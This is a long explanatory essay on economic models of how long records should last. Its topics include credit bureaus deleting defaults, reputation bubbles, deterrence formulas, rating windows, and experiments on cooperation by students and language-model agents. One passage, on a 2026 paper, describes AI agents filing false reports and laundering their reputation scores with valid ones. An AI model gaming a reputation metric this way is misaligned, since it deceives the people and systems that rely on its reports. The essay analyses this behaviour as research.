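American credit bureaus do the reverse, deleting defaults after some years while they may report good accounts indefinitely. Elul and Gottardi approve of this, since in their model deleting successes would only weaken effort. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo warn that this practice could shut people without records out of high-risk credit markets, and they consider the French and New Zealand rules safer than the American or Australian ones. They also see a problem with the European right to have personal information removed from search results on request, because people will ask to have bad records removed but not good ones.

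The two papers disagree because each leaves out the main problem in the other. A visible good record rewards borrowers for working hard, but it also draws buyers away from everyone without one, which makes it harder to find out who among them has improved. In ordinary consumer credit, a market collapse looks unlikely. Elul and Gottardi report that 19 percent of young Americans who got their first credit card in 2004 were in default that year. Lenders gave them cards anyway, so they evidently thought the average applicant with a blank file was worth the risk. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's warning applies to markets where the average applicant isn't worth the risk, such as lending to people with very uncertain incomes.

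If the average seller is worth buying from, trade continues under any deletion rule, though it is still best to delete bad records somewhat before buyers would be willing to overlook them. Deletion can also fail if sellers change so quickly that last month's feedback is out of date by the time anyone can use it. If sellers change four times as fast as in the example, so that a is 0.32 and b is 0.48, the average is still 40 percent, but even keeping bad records as long as possible leaves only 45 percent good sellers among the blank files, which is too few.

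### Who has to do the forgetting

A lender that can see a default has no reason to ignore it, because it would lose money on the next loan while the borrower got the benefit of a second chance. Elul and Gottardi conclude that forgetting has to come from regulation.

Elul and Gottardi also considered an agreement among lenders to overlook the first default and cut borrowers off only after the second. Forgetting works better because it hides the first default. Under the agreement, lenders would still know that the borrower is risky and charge her more, so she would lose the low rate that makes hard work worthwhile. In the paper's numerical example, she gets no loan even with the agreement.

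The buyers in the other model have the same problem. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo wrote in 2018 that the market may not "forgive" a seller unless someone makes it "forget". A government doesn't have to do this. They show that a monopoly platform that charges sellers a fee on each sale would choose the socially best deletion rule by itself, because it can take the whole gain from trade through its fees. Competing platforms or credit bureaus have less of this incentive, since a lender would rather buy reports from the bureau that shows more. But bureaus can voluntarily delete some records early if they all do it. The big American bureaus drop Chapter 13 bankruptcies three years before the law requires it.

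Sellers should not control the deletion of their own records. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a market where most sellers are honest but a few opportunists can erase their records. A short clean record is then weak evidence of honesty, because an opportunist may have erased the bad entries, so an honest seller can prove herself only by building up a long record. If erasing is cheap enough and sellers stay in the market long enough, building that record takes so long that an honest seller's expected lifetime payoff is close to what she would get if nobody ever trusted her. This is true no matter how patient she is or how few opportunists there are. A fixed deletion rule avoids the problem because buyers know how long any bad record stays visible.

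### Cheating once the file is clean

Sellers can exploit even a fixed rule if they choose when to cheat. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies a long-lived seller who meets a new buyer each period. Buyers see only his last few periods of play. Some sellers never cheat, while opportunists behave well only when it is profitable.

Suppose each buyer sees only a seller's last five sales. An opportunist cheats once, which puts a mark on his file. After five honest sales, the mark is no longer visible and his file looks like an honest seller's. The next buyer trusts him fully, and he cheats again.

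Buyers who can still see the mark on the seller's record know he is willing to cheat. They buy anyway because they also know he wants a clean record more than he wants to cheat them. Each honest sale brings him closer to a clean record, and buyers trust him a little more as he goes. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. As with an overpriced share, people who can see the problem profit from going along with it, and a later buyer who can't see it takes the loss.

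If half of all sellers are opportunists who follow this cycle and each buyer sees a seller's last K sales, a buyer who deals with a seller with a clean file gets cheated with probability 1/(K + 2), or one time in seven when K is 5 and one in twelve when K is 10. Longer records therefore protect buyers better, as long as opportunists still find it worth waiting for a clean file. But limited records also give a known cheat a reason to behave honestly most of the time, which he wouldn't have if his file could never recover.

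The online marketplace eBay moved towards such a system in 2008, when it began to base a seller's summary score on only the past year's feedback. Older feedback stayed available to anyone who looked for it. Buyers who look only at the score are like Liu and Skrzypacz's uninformed buyers, while those who also check the older feedback can see a past fraud and avoid a repeat of it.

Memory can also fade gradually. In *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, buyers see a random sample of past periods, with older periods less likely to be included. If the chance of seeing a period falls too fast as it ages, the seller ignores his reputation and does whatever earns him the most today.

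### Luck, change and patience

The woman who defaulted after a month in hospital resembles Elul and Gottardi's risky borrower, who can fail despite her best efforts. The man who ran up his card with no intention of paying is closer to Liu and Skrzypacz's opportunist. When their records expire, she gets a second chance and he can run up another debt he doesn't mean to pay. The table lists each model's assumptions about the people whose records disappear.

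| | Elul and Gottardi | Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo | Liu and Skrzypacz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do types change? | No | Yes, but not too fast | No |
| Cause of a bad record | Bad luck or low effort | The seller has turned bad | A decision to cheat |
| Role of average quality | Forgetting helps if it is not too low | Full records end trade if it is low | Buyers need enough honest sellers to trust a clean file |
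| Role of patience | Borrowers must be patient | Sellers may be impatient or very patient | The seller must be willing to wait for a clean file |

Low average quality weakens the case for forgetting in one of the first two models and strengthens it in the other. In Elul and Gottardi's model, forgetting defaults works poorly when most borrowers are risky, because pooling them with the few safe borrowers hardly lowers their interest rate. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, a market with many bad sellers needs deletion to survive. A regulator who knows only that a market is risky therefore can't tell which result applies. She also needs to know whether borrowers' prospects change faster than their records, and whether they could have avoided defaulting by trying harder.

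Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's result is more complicated when sellers are patient, but it still holds. A patient seller who has turned good while her bad record is still visible might sell at a loss to prove it, which rules out some deletion policies. A borrower usually can't do this because she lacks the money, which is why she applied for the loan. Adding effort to the model also reduces the number of policies that work, but some remain if the effort is not too burdensome.

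Evidence on total lending only partly supports these models. Elul and Gottardi point out that countries whose bureaus delete defaults have more private credit relative to GDP than countries whose bureaus never do. But at most eleven countries with a bureau never deleted defaults, and they may differ from the others in many ways. A Swedish reform is more informative. According to Elul and Gottardi, Bos and Nakamura (2013) found that when Sweden shortened the retention period, lenders became stricter with people who had poor records and defaults rose, yet total credit increased. In Chile, by contrast, total borrowing fell after the mass deletion of 2012.

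Elul and Gottardi's model can fit both outcomes, because forgetting helps under some conditions and harms under others, so market-wide totals are a weak test of it. The model also predicts that changing the retention period will change access to credit most for people with the lowest scores, and interest rates and default rates most for people with middle scores. Researchers could test this the next time a country changes its rules.

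## How long must a record last to deter?

A record deters cheating if it stays visible long enough for the cheat to lose more from it than they gained by cheating. In a simple example, that takes four periods. Each period after that adds less deterrence than the one before and prolongs the harm to honest people with mistaken records. Among strangers, some kinds of record can't sustain cooperation however long they last.

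### One gain against several years of cost

Suppose cheating brings a single gain of g, and the record of it then costs the cheat ℓ in each of the next T periods, for instance through dearer loans. With a discount factor of δ, a cost that arrives k periods from now counts for only δᵏ of its size. At the moment of temptation, the record's total cost is therefore ℓ(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ). Summing the series, cheating does not pay if

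g ≤ ℓδ(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ)

Suppose a violation brings a gain of 3 and the resulting record imposes a loss of 1 per period. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the discounted losses add up to 2.44 over three periods and 3.10 over four, so the record must last four periods to deter. If δ is 0.8, it must last seven. If δ is 0.7, no length is enough, because even a permanent record imposes a total loss of only 2.33. In this example, people with a δ below 0.75 care too little about the future for any retention period to deter them.

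The last period of a record adds only ℓδᵀ to the total loss it imposes. If a period is a year and δ is 0.9, a three-year record has 27 percent of the deterrent force of a permanent one, a seven-year record has 52 percent, and a ten-year record has 65 percent. Extending a record from seven years to ten adds less deterrence than the first two years provide.

A heavier penalty can replace a longer one, and it also deters impatient people. If the record lowers a person's payoff by 2 per period, two periods are enough at a δ of 0.9, and three are enough at 0.7, where no length was enough under the lighter penalty.

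Deterrence depends on how long people expect a record to last (T) when they decide whether to cheat. Cutting the legal period for bankruptcy flags from ten years to seven would therefore change nothing in the formula for borrowers who don't know that the flags come off.

### Honest people with bad records

Now suppose that a party who behaves well still gets a false mark with probability ε in each period when its file is clean. The woman who defaulted after a month in hospital couldn't have avoided it, so for deterrence her default works like a false mark, even though it was real.

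Let D be how much better off a party is with a clean file than at the start of a marked spell, and let A = (1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ), which is the discounted number of periods that the mark lasts. Without errors, D is simply ℓA. With errors, a clean file is worth less because its owner may lose it anyway. In each of those periods she runs a risk ε of losing D one period later, so

D = ℓA − εδA·D, which gives D = ℓA/(1 + εδA)

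Cheating raises the chance of a mark from ε to 1. It therefore adds 1 − ε to the chance of losing D in the next period, and cheating does not pay if

g ≤ (1 − ε)δℓA/(1 + εδA)

Errors weaken deterrence in two ways. Good behavior no longer guarantees a clean file, which is why the formula includes 1 − ε, and a clean file doesn't last, which is why it includes the denominator. With a δ of 0.9 and false marks in 2 percent of clean periods, the record in the example has to last five periods instead of four.

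Honest parties are sometimes marked by mistake, and they too carry the mark for those five periods. An honest party's clean spell lasts 1/ε periods on average, or 50 here, and a marked spell lasts T, so the party is marked for a share T/(T + 1/ε) of the time. The table uses the same δ and ε and a cost of 1 per period.

| Periods the record lasts | Largest gain it deters without errors | Largest gain it deters with errors | Share of time an honest party is marked |
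|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.10 | 2.86 | 7% |
| 5 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 9% |
| 7 | 4.70 | 4.21 | 12% |
| 10 | 5.86 | 5.14 | 17% |
| 50 | 8.95 | 7.44 | 50% |
| Forever | 9.00 | 7.47 | 100% in the end |

Extending the record from 10 periods to 50 deters cheating that would gain 45 percent more, but it triples the time that honest parties spend marked. Making the record permanent then adds almost no deterrence, and eventually everyone has a mark. In the example, even a permanent record fails to deter cheating once more than one in six clean periods produces a false mark, or one in sixteen if δ is 0.8.

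Missed offences matter even more. If a cheat gets a mark only half the time, the 1 − ε in the condition becomes 0.5 − ε, and the record has to last 15 periods instead of five. Honest parties would then carry a mark 23 percent of the time. Better detection therefore deters cheating with much less harm to honest parties than longer retention does.

### Lenders who can see the date

The formula takes ℓ as given, but ℓ depends on whether strangers who see the record turn the marked person away. They will do so only if they find it worthwhile, and they may not when the record is close to expiring.

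*Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) studies this problem in a large society where people keep meeting new partners and records last for a limited time. In the case of a four-period record without errors, suppose a lender can see exactly when each borrower defaulted. A borrower in the last period of her record will have a clean file next period if she repays and a new four-period record if she defaults. Borrowers with clean files face the same choice, so if they repay, she will too, and a lender can profit by lending to her.

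Once lenders realise this, default shuts a borrower out for three periods instead of four. She loses only 2.44 over three periods, less than the 3 she gains by defaulting, so everyone defaults and nobody lends. A seven-period record also fails, but after more steps. Lenders start to trust people in the seventh period, which puts those in the sixth in the same position, and so on until the exclusion is too short to deter. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that trust can't last in this setting if lenders have perfect information about recent defaults. Their proof covers only equilibria that would survive small random differences in what people want.

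Their solution is for the record-keeper to create adverse selection deliberately by hiding the date of a default. Suppose the lender learns only that a borrower defaulted at some point in the last four periods. A borrower who has just defaulted will be shut out for three more periods whatever she does. Another default would add only one period to her exclusion, so she would default again if she got a loan. Only borrowers in their last period of exclusion would repay. If marked borrowers are spread evenly over the four periods, that is one in four, which is too few for most lenders. The lender therefore refuses all of them, which makes the full four periods of exclusion credible.

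American credit reports show dates, yet card limits still jumped when bankruptcy flags came off in Dobbie and colleagues' data. Lenders had evidently not started to treat people with nearly expired flags as if they had clean files. The likely reason is that real borrowers differ in more than their records. An old bankruptcy still predicted missed payments, so lenders had grounds to be wary until the flag came off. The unravelling is a bigger danger where an old offence is a poor guide to the offender's future behaviour and only the threat of exclusion keeps people honest.

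### Punishing a cheat without looking like one

Both players can cheat in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas only the borrower can cheat in a loan. A player who defects to punish a known cheat may get a mark on their own record for it. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) examines what a record must contain for cooperation to survive in a large population where strangers see only each other's records.

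Suppose the record lists only a player's own moves, as eBay's ratings roughly do. With the payoffs used earlier (5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 0 for being cheated), defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector. It also damages the player's record, which loses him F points in later games. F is the same in both cases because the record doesn't show what the other player did. A player cooperates with a cooperator only if F is more than 2, and punishes a cheat by defecting only if F is less than 1. F can't meet both conditions, so either nobody cooperates or nobody punishes. Without punishment there is no reason to cooperate, so this kind of record doesn't deter cheating however long it is kept.

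This impossibility holds whenever a player gains at least as much by defecting against a cooperator as by defecting against a defector. Clark and colleagues prove it for equilibria in which every player strictly prefers the prescribed move, and they note that Takahashi (2010) and Heller and Mohlin (2018) reached the same conclusion in related models.

The problem goes away if the record also lists what the partner did, because strangers can tell a player who cheated a cooperator from one who defected against a defector. The following rule then works. Everyone starts in good standing and cooperates with others in good standing. A player who cheats goes into bad standing, and he and everyone he meets defect against each other. After M such rounds he returns to good standing. With the payoffs above and a δ of 0.9, two rounds are enough, since he gains 2 points by cheating and then loses 2 points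 in each of the two rounds, a discounted loss of 3.42. As in the formula, M has to be large enough to deter cheating and small enough that most players are in good standing despite errors.

Under this rule, the mark comes off after M rounds of punishment, however long those take. A defaulter who doesn't apply for loans can wait out a seven-year credit record with little harm, but a player in bad standing can't wait out the mark, because time away from the game doesn't count. Airbnb has some of the information such a rule needs, because users can look up what their partners said about earlier partners.

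The other solution is to let players refuse to deal. If refusing leaves both sides worse off than cooperating, nobody is tempted to refuse a cooperator, so records can leave out refusals and show only defections. Records of a player's own moves are then sufficient. Clark and colleagues connect this to a debate about human evolution, in which some researchers argue that people sustain cooperation mainly by avoiding cheats and others argue that people must actively punish them. Lenders are in the easier position because turning down a defaulter can't count against a bank.

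### Counting offences instead of timing them

A record can also take effect only after a few offences. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) analyses a count that rises by one with every recorded defection and never falls. Two players cooperate if both their counts are below K, and otherwise both defect.

The count never expires, so K must serve the purpose that T serves elsewhere. If K is too low, false marks push too many honest players over the limit. With false marks in 2 percent of rounds, a player who always cooperates reaches three marks after 150 rounds on average, and real players reach three sooner because defecting against someone with a bad record also adds a mark. If K is too high, a player with a clean record can cheat freely until he nears the limit. With any fixed K, nearly everyone ends up with a bad record if players live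 long enough. The model avoids this only because old players leave and newcomers with empty records replace them.

Such counts work only when it hurts enough to cooperate with a defector. Put the payoffs on a scale where mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1. Let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and s the loss from cooperating with a defector. The condition is

g < s/(1 + s)

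In the earlier payoff table, g is 1 and s is 0.5, so the condition fails. It holds in situations like birds mobbing a predator, where acting alone is far more dangerous than acting together. Even then, some players always have bad records. When lives are long and errors rare, the largest possible share of cooperators is s/(1 + s), or 71 percent if s is 2.5.

Clark and colleagues found that letting players work off their marks through good behavior doesn't raise the maximum level of cooperation. More complicated rules do, and the 2021 paper shows that cooperation can become nearly universal if s is greater than g and either g is below 1 or s is above g + g².

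One such rule makes each mark count only some of the time. For example, strangers who meet on a Monday might look only at what each other did on past Mondays. Someone who cheats on a Monday would then lose others' cooperation on every later Monday, but not on the other six days. This limits the harm from a single error while keeping the record permanent.

If g is 1 or more, cooperation requires some players to cooperate with everyone, including known cheats. In the paper's construction, these are the players one mark away from permanent exclusion. They have the most to lose from another mark, so they accept being cheated to avoid one. This keeps players out of the excluded group for longer. With fewer excluded players around, everyone else has less reason to defect and collects marks more slowly. The construction also has newcomers defect until they have collected a certain number of marks,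 which makes it better as a proof that cooperation is possible than as a design for a real platform.

### Records that nobody can read

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, compare two ways that strangers can have no information about a partner. In their game, a donor can give up c to provide a recipient with a benefit b. Strangers help people with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones.

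In the first version, others see the donor's action only some of the time, and her reputation doesn't change when nobody sees it. This doesn't affect whether cooperation survives, because the reputation she earns also lasts longer. If others see one action in four, a good action is a quarter as likely to improve her reputation, but the improvement lasts four times as long.

In the second version, which they call reputation fading, a donor can read the recipient's reputation only with probability q and otherwise treats it as unknown. Cooperation then requires

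qb > c

If donors can read half of all reputations, the benefit of help must be more than twice its cost. Nothing makes up for the loss in this case, because a bad reputation does not hurt its owner in the rounds when nobody can read it. The reputation loses its effect suddenly and at random, rather than gradually as it does under a fading weight.

The condition is the deterrence formula for a record that lasts one round, with no discounting. The same reasoning applies to longer records. If strangers can read the record only half the time, its average penalty per period falls from 1 to 0.5, and in the first example without errors the record would have to last eleven periods instead of four.

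For full cooperation, donors must treat people with unknown reputations as if they were good, which Kim and Murase compare to the presumption of innocence. They also found that donors can make up for unreadable reputations by actively harming people with bad ones, provided that punishing doesn't reduce the donor's own payoff too much. If b is twice c and the harm is four times c, cooperation survives as long as donors can read more than one reputation in six, compared with one in two if they only refuse help. Harsh punishment works here because when a record is unreadable, bad people escape punishment but good people aren't hurt. If errors instead give good people bad reputations, harsh punishment often leaves everyone worse off than if nobody cooperated. A heavier penalty is therefore a good substitute for a longer record only if false marks are rare.

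All this assumes that people agree on each other's reputations. Kim and Murase point out that if people form separate opinions, seeing fewer actions makes them disagree more, and cooperation can collapse.

### When a longer memory makes buyers lenient

Many rating systems show totals without dates. The Better Business Bureau, for example, ranks firms on their overall performance in the last 36 months, according to *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022). The paper studies buyers who see how many of the last K sales a seller cut corners on, but not which ones.

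A longer memory lets more buyers see each lapse but makes each buyer less willing to act on it. Suppose a buyer walks away if she thinks the chance that the seller will cut corners today is above 20 percent, and everyone expects an opportunistic seller to do so once every K sales. If K is 4, a buyer who sees one lapse puts the chance at about 25 percent and leaves. If K is 10, she puts it at about 10 percent and buys. The seller can then cut corners once every ten sales, as buyers expect, without losing any of them.

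Pei proves that sellers behave well almost all the time in every equilibrium if and only if the record length, K, is below some limit. Above that limit, sellers may still behave well, but they may also cheat periodically. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, by contrast, longer records protect buyers better. Liu and Skrzypacz's buyers, unlike Pei's, know the order of past sales, so they can tell how close a seller is to a clean record. Liu and Skrzypacz also assume that cheating is more profitable when buyers trust the seller more, while Pei assumes the opposite. The first assumption fits confidence tricks, and Pei's fits a business where good work saves more trouble when customers cooperate.

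### Fixed windows and fading weights

A fixed window gives a record its full effect until a set date and none afterwards. Under a fading weight, the cost starts at ℓ and shrinks to a fraction w of its previous size each period, so the total cost that deters is

ℓ(δ + δ²w + δ³w² + …) = ℓδ/(1 − δw)

To deter a gain of 3 when ℓ is 1 and δ is 0.9, w must be at least 0.78. At 0.78, the record's weight halves about every 2.8 periods, and a party with a false mark loses a total of 4.5, spread over many periods. Under the four-period window, that party loses 4, and the window deters slightly more. The window does better because people discount later losses when they decide whether to cheat, but a party with a false mark still suffers those losses in full. If the loss a record can cause in one period is limited, a given level of deterrence causes the least suffering when the full penalty applies for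 as short a time as possible.

Fading weights are better at deterring people who have already offended. If the window works as a simple flag, a second offence right after the first only extends the flag by one period, a penalty of 0.66 in the example. If each offence has its own fading weight and the weights add up, the second offence carries the same penalty as the first. A window that counts offences would also do this, so the weakness comes more from the flag than from the window.

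Online marketplaces often show the average of a seller's ratings over a window of recent sales. In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari look for the window length that keeps the widest range of sellers honest. One bad rating in a window of W sales lowers the average by 1/W and stays for W sales, so a longer window spreads the same total damage over more sales. If buyers pay in proportion to the average, a longer window can only weaken deterrence, because sellers discount later losses.

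But buyers may pay a premium for near-perfect scores. If the price is proportional to the square of the share of good ratings, a bad rating costs an otherwise perfect seller 1 − (1 − 1/W)² of the price on each of the next W sales. The window that deters best is then about three sales long if δ is 0.9 and about ten if it is 0.99. This fits Aperjis and Johari's finding that longer windows tend to make patient sellers more honest. They also found that longer windows tend to make high-quality sellers less honest, so the best length depends on the seller.

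Whether the window counts sales or months also matters. A seller can push a bad rating out of a 50-sale window by quickly selling 50 cheap items honestly, but he can't shorten a window measured in months. The same distinction applies when ratings lose weight gradually. In the original version of the beta reputation system, a widely used scoring formula, each new rating reduces the weight of the earlier ones. Chard and colleagues changed this in Cairn, their rating service for AI agents, so that ratings lose weight with elapsed time. A busy agent can still dilute a bad rating with many good ones, but it can't make the bad one lose weight faster.

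### Cheating after the record clears

Under a fixed window, the day a record clears is a natural time to cheat again, as it was for Liu and Skrzypacz's opportunist. Strangers offer the largest loans and the most trust to people with clean files, so g is highest just after the old record clears. The retention period therefore has to satisfy the formula for the gain available with a clean file. If a clean file raises the gain in the first example from 3 to 4, the record has to last six periods instead of four.

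A record whose weight fades gradually has no expiry date, but a patient cheat can still wait for his score to recover. For a system in which researchers rate one another's work, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes two defenses, one of which is to compare a person's recent behavior with his long-term behavior. A cheat who alternates between honest behavior and cheating can look fine on either measure alone. The comparison requires keeping the score's history as well as its current value, so the system can't really forget.

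The other is to publish how much evidence lies behind a score. With r good and s bad ratings (s is a count here), both reduced by a forgetting factor every period, the uncertainty is

u = 2/(r + s + 2)

A newcomer with no ratings has an uncertainty of 1. Someone with ten good and ten bad ratings has the same expected score of one half, but an uncertainty of 0.09. As the ratings fade, his uncertainty rises back towards 1. Strangers can then see that they know little about him and start with small deals, which reduces what he could gain by cheating. After a fixed expiry, by contrast, his file looks just like that of someone who never offended.

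### Good reports that cover for bad ones

Some scoring rules let offenders clear their own records before any retention period ends. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) analyses agents whose reputations rise when they file valid reports and fall when they file false ones. If a valid report offsets a false one equally, an agent can file false reports forever and launder its record with valid ones. In the long run its reputation settles at

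(1 − p)/(1 + (k − 1)p)

where p is the share of its reports that are false and k is how heavily a false one counts. If one report in five is false, the reputation settles at 0.80 when k is 1 and at 0.44 when k is 5. A higher k lowers the level at which the reputation settles, but the agent can stay there indefinitely.

The laundering stops only if each new false report counts for more than the last. An agent that files twice as many false reports then needs about four times as many valid ones to keep the same reputation, and any agent whose share of false reports stays fixed eventually loses its reputation. This includes an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes. After enough reports, it is in the same position as an honest party under permanent records, so an escalating penalty also needs some form of expiry.

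No retention period deters offenders who can leave bad entries out of their own records, as with the sellers discussed earlier who could erase theirs. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) studies this problem in large populations where players meet a new partner each period, and finds that long-lived sellers almost never supply good quality.

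## Do people and AI agents cooperate better when they remember less?

People and language models both cooperate far more when they are shown a round or two of past play than when they are shown none. Longer histories than that made many language models cooperate less, and one experiment found a similar but smaller effect among students. The drop came mostly from the defections in the histories, though, and some models cooperated almost perfectly regardless of how much history they were shown.

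### How one mistake becomes a feud

Tit-for-tat is a simple way to reward cooperation and punish cheating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who uses it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose Ann and Ben both play this way, and in the second round a glitch turns Ann's cooperation into a defection.

| Round | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
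| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects |

In round 3 Ben copies Ann's mistake while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. From then on, each punishes the other's last punishment. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), they take turns getting 5 and 0, so each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3.

Only another mistake can end the feud, and it is just as likely to make things worse. If the player about to defect cooperates by mistake, both cooperate again, but if the player about to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect in every round until a further mistake sets them taking turns defecting again. In a long game with rare mistakes, Ann and Ben both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, take turns defecting in half, and both defect in the remaining quarter. Each therefore cooperates only half the time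 and averages 2.25 points per round. Making mistakes rarer doesn't help, because feuds start less often but last longer.

A tit-for-tat player remembers only a single round, so a short record is no protection against this kind of feud.

Language models get into similar feuds. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, played 30 rounds while a program reversed one move in ten. In one game, an agent defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". After that, one would return to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had decided that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

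### Forgiving one defection in three

*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) defines generous tit-for-tat as a strategy that always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. If Ann and Ben both use this strategy and are taking turns defecting, the feud ends as soon as one of them cooperates after the other's defection, which takes 1/q rounds on average.

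If q is too high, cheating pays. A player who cheats once gains 2 points. If he cooperates in the next round, the other player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and he then gets 0 instead of 3. If he values the next round as much as this one, cheating does not pay if

2 ≤ 3(1 − q), which gives q ≤ 1/3

With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit falls to about 0.26, because the punishment comes a round later than the gain. Cheating in every round is less of a threat because it pays only if q is above one half.

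Forgiving a third of defections undoes most of the damage that mistakes do to cooperation. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, two players who forgive this often cooperate 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under plain tit-for-tat. Even if one move in ten goes wrong, they cooperate 79 percent of the time. Because the forgiveness is random, a cheat can't plan around it as he could with a fixed expiry date, when he would know exactly when his record will be clean.

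Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer sometimes changed a player's intended move. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning that players did not retaliate after a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning that players tried to return to cooperation after punishing someone.

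Forgetting can make players harsher, because leniency takes more memory than retaliation. A player who retaliates only after two defections in a row has to remember two rounds, since someone who sees only the last round can't tell a first offence from a second.

### Students who could see up to four rounds

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, varied how much 368 university students could remember. The students played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with a random partner each round. Before each move, each student saw on screen what she and that partner had done in their last zero, one, two, three or four meetings, depending on her group. Students didn't know who their partner was, so they could not add to this from their own memories.

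Students who saw no history ended up cooperating about 10 percent of the time. In each of the other four groups, cooperation rose above 50 percent by the end. It was highest, at about 60 percent, with two rounds of history, which was significantly higher than with none or with four. The difference between two rounds and four was small compared with the gain from having any history at all.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two effects that pull in opposite directions. Most students cooperated if their partner had cooperated in more than half of the visible meetings. The model gives the probability that one such player cooperates with another as

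(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L)

where L is the number of meetings she can see and n is how many times the partner cooperated in them. The second factor allows for unprovoked cheating between players who have so far only cooperated. With the fitted σ of 0.30, the chance of this is 30 percent when they can see one meeting, 9 percent with two and under 1 percent with four. A longer record of good behavior therefore makes cooperation more secure.

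The first factor represents how much remembered defections discourage a player from cooperating. With the fitted α of 0.097, it is 0.87 if the partner cooperated in one of the last two meetings, but 0.76 if he cooperated in two of the last four. The same share of defections therefore lowers the factor more in a longer record. The formula's good fit is weak evidence, because Ma and colleagues fitted two numbers to only four average cooperation rates. But they also saw the effect directly. When every visible meeting was a mutual defection, students who could see only one were more likely to try cooperating again than those who could see two or more.

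Four meetings is still a very short memory, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would cooperate less with a record of forty. Each pair also had its own history, so how a person treated one partner couldn't affect how others treated that person.

### A model where better memory helps

In simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, players cooperated more when they had a better memory of how well strategies had done. One hundred players met in pairs and played long repeated games. A player who cooperated gave up 1 point to give the other 3 or 10. However much players remembered about payoffs, they based their moves only on the partner's last move. Occasionally, one player compared payoffs with another and tended to copy the strategy that had earned more.

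When players compared their average payoffs over all their games, cooperation reached 52 percent with the low benefit and 98 percent with the high one. When they compared only the payoffs from their last round, it reached 37 and 51 percent.

The gap arises because cooperators sometimes forgive. When a partner forgives someone who always defects, the defector earns more in that round than any cooperator. Players who see only that round will copy him, but his average also includes the many rounds in which partners retaliated. With the high benefit and long games, cooperators can therefore forgive up to nine in ten defections if everyone compares averages, but only half if everyone looks at one round.

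This is consistent with the student experiment, because remembering past payoffs is different from remembering who cheated. People need to look back fairly far to see that forgiving benefits them, but they don't need a complete record. Players who compared their last two or three payoffs cooperated almost as much as those who compared full averages.

### Seven language models and up to eighty rounds

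Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested much longer histories on AI agents. They used seven open-weight language models, which anyone can download, and had copies of each model play one another for up to 500 rounds. In the prompt, they told each agent that there was a 99 percent chance of another round and asked it to maximise its long-run total. They also listed the most recent rounds, varying the number listed (the history length) from 0 to 80, and ran each combination three times. The agents wrote out their reasoning before each move.

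Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played three games with a similar conflict between private and joint gain. In the public goods game, each of three players can put a point into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who claimed less gets 2 extra points and the other loses 2. In the trust game, two players get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator can get 20.

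Cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in six of the 28.

| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prisoner's dilemma | 36.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
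| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

Cooperation fell even when the history was fairly short. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 85 percent of its prisoner's dilemma moves when it was given three rounds of history, but in only 36 percent when it was given five.

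Liu and colleagues class the other ten combinations as immune, because cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more. This leaves out the games with no history, and two of the ten fell below 95 percent at other history lengths. Llama-4-Scout almost never cooperated in the traveler's dilemma with a one-round history, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell to 90 percent in the trust game with a ten-round history. The 18 also include a borderline case, Mistral-7B's small decline in the trust game.

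In the prisoner's dilemma, the game behind most of the theory, five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round once they could see at least one past round. The same model could be unaffected in one game but not in another, as the two rows for Llama-3.3-70B show.

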